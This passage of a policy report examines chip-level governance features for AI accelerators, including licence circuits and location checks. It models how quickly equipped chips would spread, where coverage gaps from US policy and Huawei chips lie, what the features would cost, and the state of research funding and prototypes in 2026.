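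The warning about efficiency matters most for features that take years to deploy. Suppose designers build a chip in 2027 to flag training runs above a certain size. By the time most data centres have that chip, a run below that size may produce an equally dangerous model. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training would not cover. Ansari found almost no proposals for governing that kind of use. A simple licence to operate the chip would stay useful for longer, because it does not depend on what the chip is doing.

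### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Chips already in service are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the industry is growing so fast. If the world's installed computing power multiplies by *g* each year, nobody retires a chip, and every new chip has the feature, then the share of computing power with the feature after *n* years is

share = 1 − 1/*g*^*n*.

If installed computing power doubles every year, chips added over two years will make up 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the total at the end of that period. Growth has recently been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold rate continues, the installed total will grow at about the same rate, and the two-year share will be 1 − 1/6.25, or 84%.

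Adding the design delay changes the results considerably. The next table assumes that work starts at the end of 2026, growth stays at 2.5-fold, and the first chips go on sale as soon as CNAS's development time ends.

| Development time | Share at end of 2028 | Share at end of 2030 | Share at end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| Four years | 0% | 0% | 84% |

Assuming that no chips are retired has little effect on the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, and that retirements barely change the total because recent shipments dominate it. The estimate depends more on the growth rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the two-year share would be only 56%.

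A high coverage percentage can also be misleading. The 16% of AI computing power that still lacks the feature after two years equals the world's total on the day the feature arrived. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that amount would be four times today's total if development took 18 months, and 39 times if it took four years.

Leaving older chips uncovered matters less for export controls than for a treaty that limits training. Smugglers' customers want recent chips, so export controls lose little if old ones lack the feature. Under a treaty, however, a state could gather its older chips and train a model as large as any that existed when the feature was introduced. Firmware could extend the controls to some of those chips, but only if the owner installed it or inspectors ensured that it was installed.

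*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly concedes that a significant part of the world's computing power will probably stay outside any hardware scheme during a long transition. It argues that a scheme should be judged by whether it makes evasion more expensive and complicated than it would be without one. That is a fair test for export controls, but a treaty partner would also want to know how much computing power the other side could still hide.

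#### When the first version has a flaw

Rapid growth in computing power spreads flawed features as quickly as good ones. Suppose researchers find a permanent flaw in a licence circuit six months after the first chips go on sale, and the manufacturer needs another 18 months to produce a corrected chip. By the time the corrected chip is ready, chips with the flaw provide 84% of the world's computing power. Two years later, they provide only 13%, but that is still more than five times the world's total when they first went on sale.

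Firmware is easier to correct, though not, as Rohlf points out, when the chip is in an adversary's hands.

### Chips outside the scheme

The calculation assumes that every new chip has the feature, which no current proposal would achieve. The largest gap would come from American policy. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not require the commerce secretary to cover chips there. If the secretary left them out and sales kept the same pattern, the act would cover at most 28% of new computing power and, two years after taking effect, about 24% of the world total.

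That could be enough for an export control, which concerns chips abroad. But it would leave many new chips in the United States without a location check, and a smuggler could buy some and ship them out. Domestic sellers would therefore need to screen their customers too.

China's own chips would leave a smaller gap in worldwide coverage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Leaving Huawei out of a worldwide scheme would lower the 84% by about three percentage points.

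*China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also puts Huawei's 2026 output at about 4% of Nvidia's, even though it assumes that Huawei will make two million chips. The article argues for keeping export controls, but its assumptions favour Huawei, which makes the low figure more convincing.

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Some analysts expect domestic chips to reach 90% of that market, as Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports. An American scheme would then miss most new chips sold legally in China. A treaty would need China to put the same features in its own chips and let others check them.

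Rohlf argues that the mechanism gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will get chips without it. This overstates the problem for export controls. Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace the smuggled ones. Old chips without the feature would become more valuable to smugglers, but nobody would make more of them once a full scheme started.

China's position could change before the strongest mechanisms are ready. Ansari expects them to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy, and warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose them. Ansari puts the loss of that leverage at about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, which supports a later date as far as Chinese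 manufacturing is concerned. But Ansari's dates also reflect training methods that spread work across many sites, and better American chips do not slow those methods.

### What the features would cost

Published figures cover only small parts of the total cost. O'Gara and colleagues list cost among the questions that still need research, and Ansari's review leaves out economic costs.

| Cost | What is known |
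|---|---|
| Location checks | Under $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance, with several dozen servers |
| Chip area | Under 1% for Petrie's licence blocks, before any extra protection against tampering |
| Engineering | Estimates of time but not of money |
| Outside testing | Proposals for prizes and test teams, without a budget |
| Lost sales | No reliable estimate |

Ansari cites researchers Brass and Aarne for the location figure. It appears to cover only the technical system, so paying officials to follow up failed checks would cost extra.

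Even a small loss of chip area could be expensive. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000. If all 5.9 million of Nvidia's chips this year sold for that much, they would bring in $236 billion. If licence circuits took up 0.5% of each chip and reduced its computing power by the same proportion, buyers would lose about $1.2 billion worth of computing a year. The loss could be lower, because designers might fit the circuits into space that does no computing. But Ansari thinks Petrie's transistor budget looks tight once designers add defences like those in bank cards, so the loss could also be higher.

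Losing foreign buyers' trust could cost more than adding the circuits. About 18% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If those countries account for the same share of Nvidia's sales, losing 5% of that business (only a guess) would cost about $2.1 billion a year. For now, foreign buyers have few alternatives, because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China and other American suppliers would face the same rules.

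Price may make Huawei's chips more attractive later. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory, will sell for about $20,000. At that price, it would move as much data to and from memory per dollar as a B300, which matters more than calculation speed for some work. But its software is less mature, so this comparison probably overstates its value.

#### Who would pay

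CNAS proposes that chip companies do most of the engineering. The Commerce Department would reward them without spending public money, by promising easier access to export markets if they built in a specified set of security features. Public agencies would fund work that the whole industry could share, such as tamper-proof enclosures, and the cybersecurity agency CISA would pay outsiders to find flaws.

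This bargain has become less attractive for China, because Washington has already allowed some H200 sales without such features and Beijing is limiting imports. It could still appeal to Nvidia in Malaysia and the four other countries where the Commerce Department began requiring licences in November. Companies would probably pass part of the cost on to customers, and if they used one design everywhere, American buyers would pay for a feature meant to control chips abroad.

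### Research money and prototypes in 2026

Spending on public research into these mechanisms is tiny compared with the market they would regulate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, and the Future of Life Institute gave about $4 million to FlexHEG projects in November 2024, roughly the price of 100 B300 chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the FlexHEG design study that Aarne and Petrie (2025) completed. There is no reliable total for spending across the field, and chip companies do not publish what they spend on related security work.

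No AI accelerator with a complete licensing or metering system is publicly known to exist, even as a prototype. Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured Petrie's security blocks or the FlexHEG design, or tested either against physical attacks. However, developers showed an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, El-Hadedy has built a working gate on a reprogrammable chip, and others have demonstrated location checks on H100s. The location checks are the closest to large-scale use, largely because they run on chips that Nvidia has already sold.
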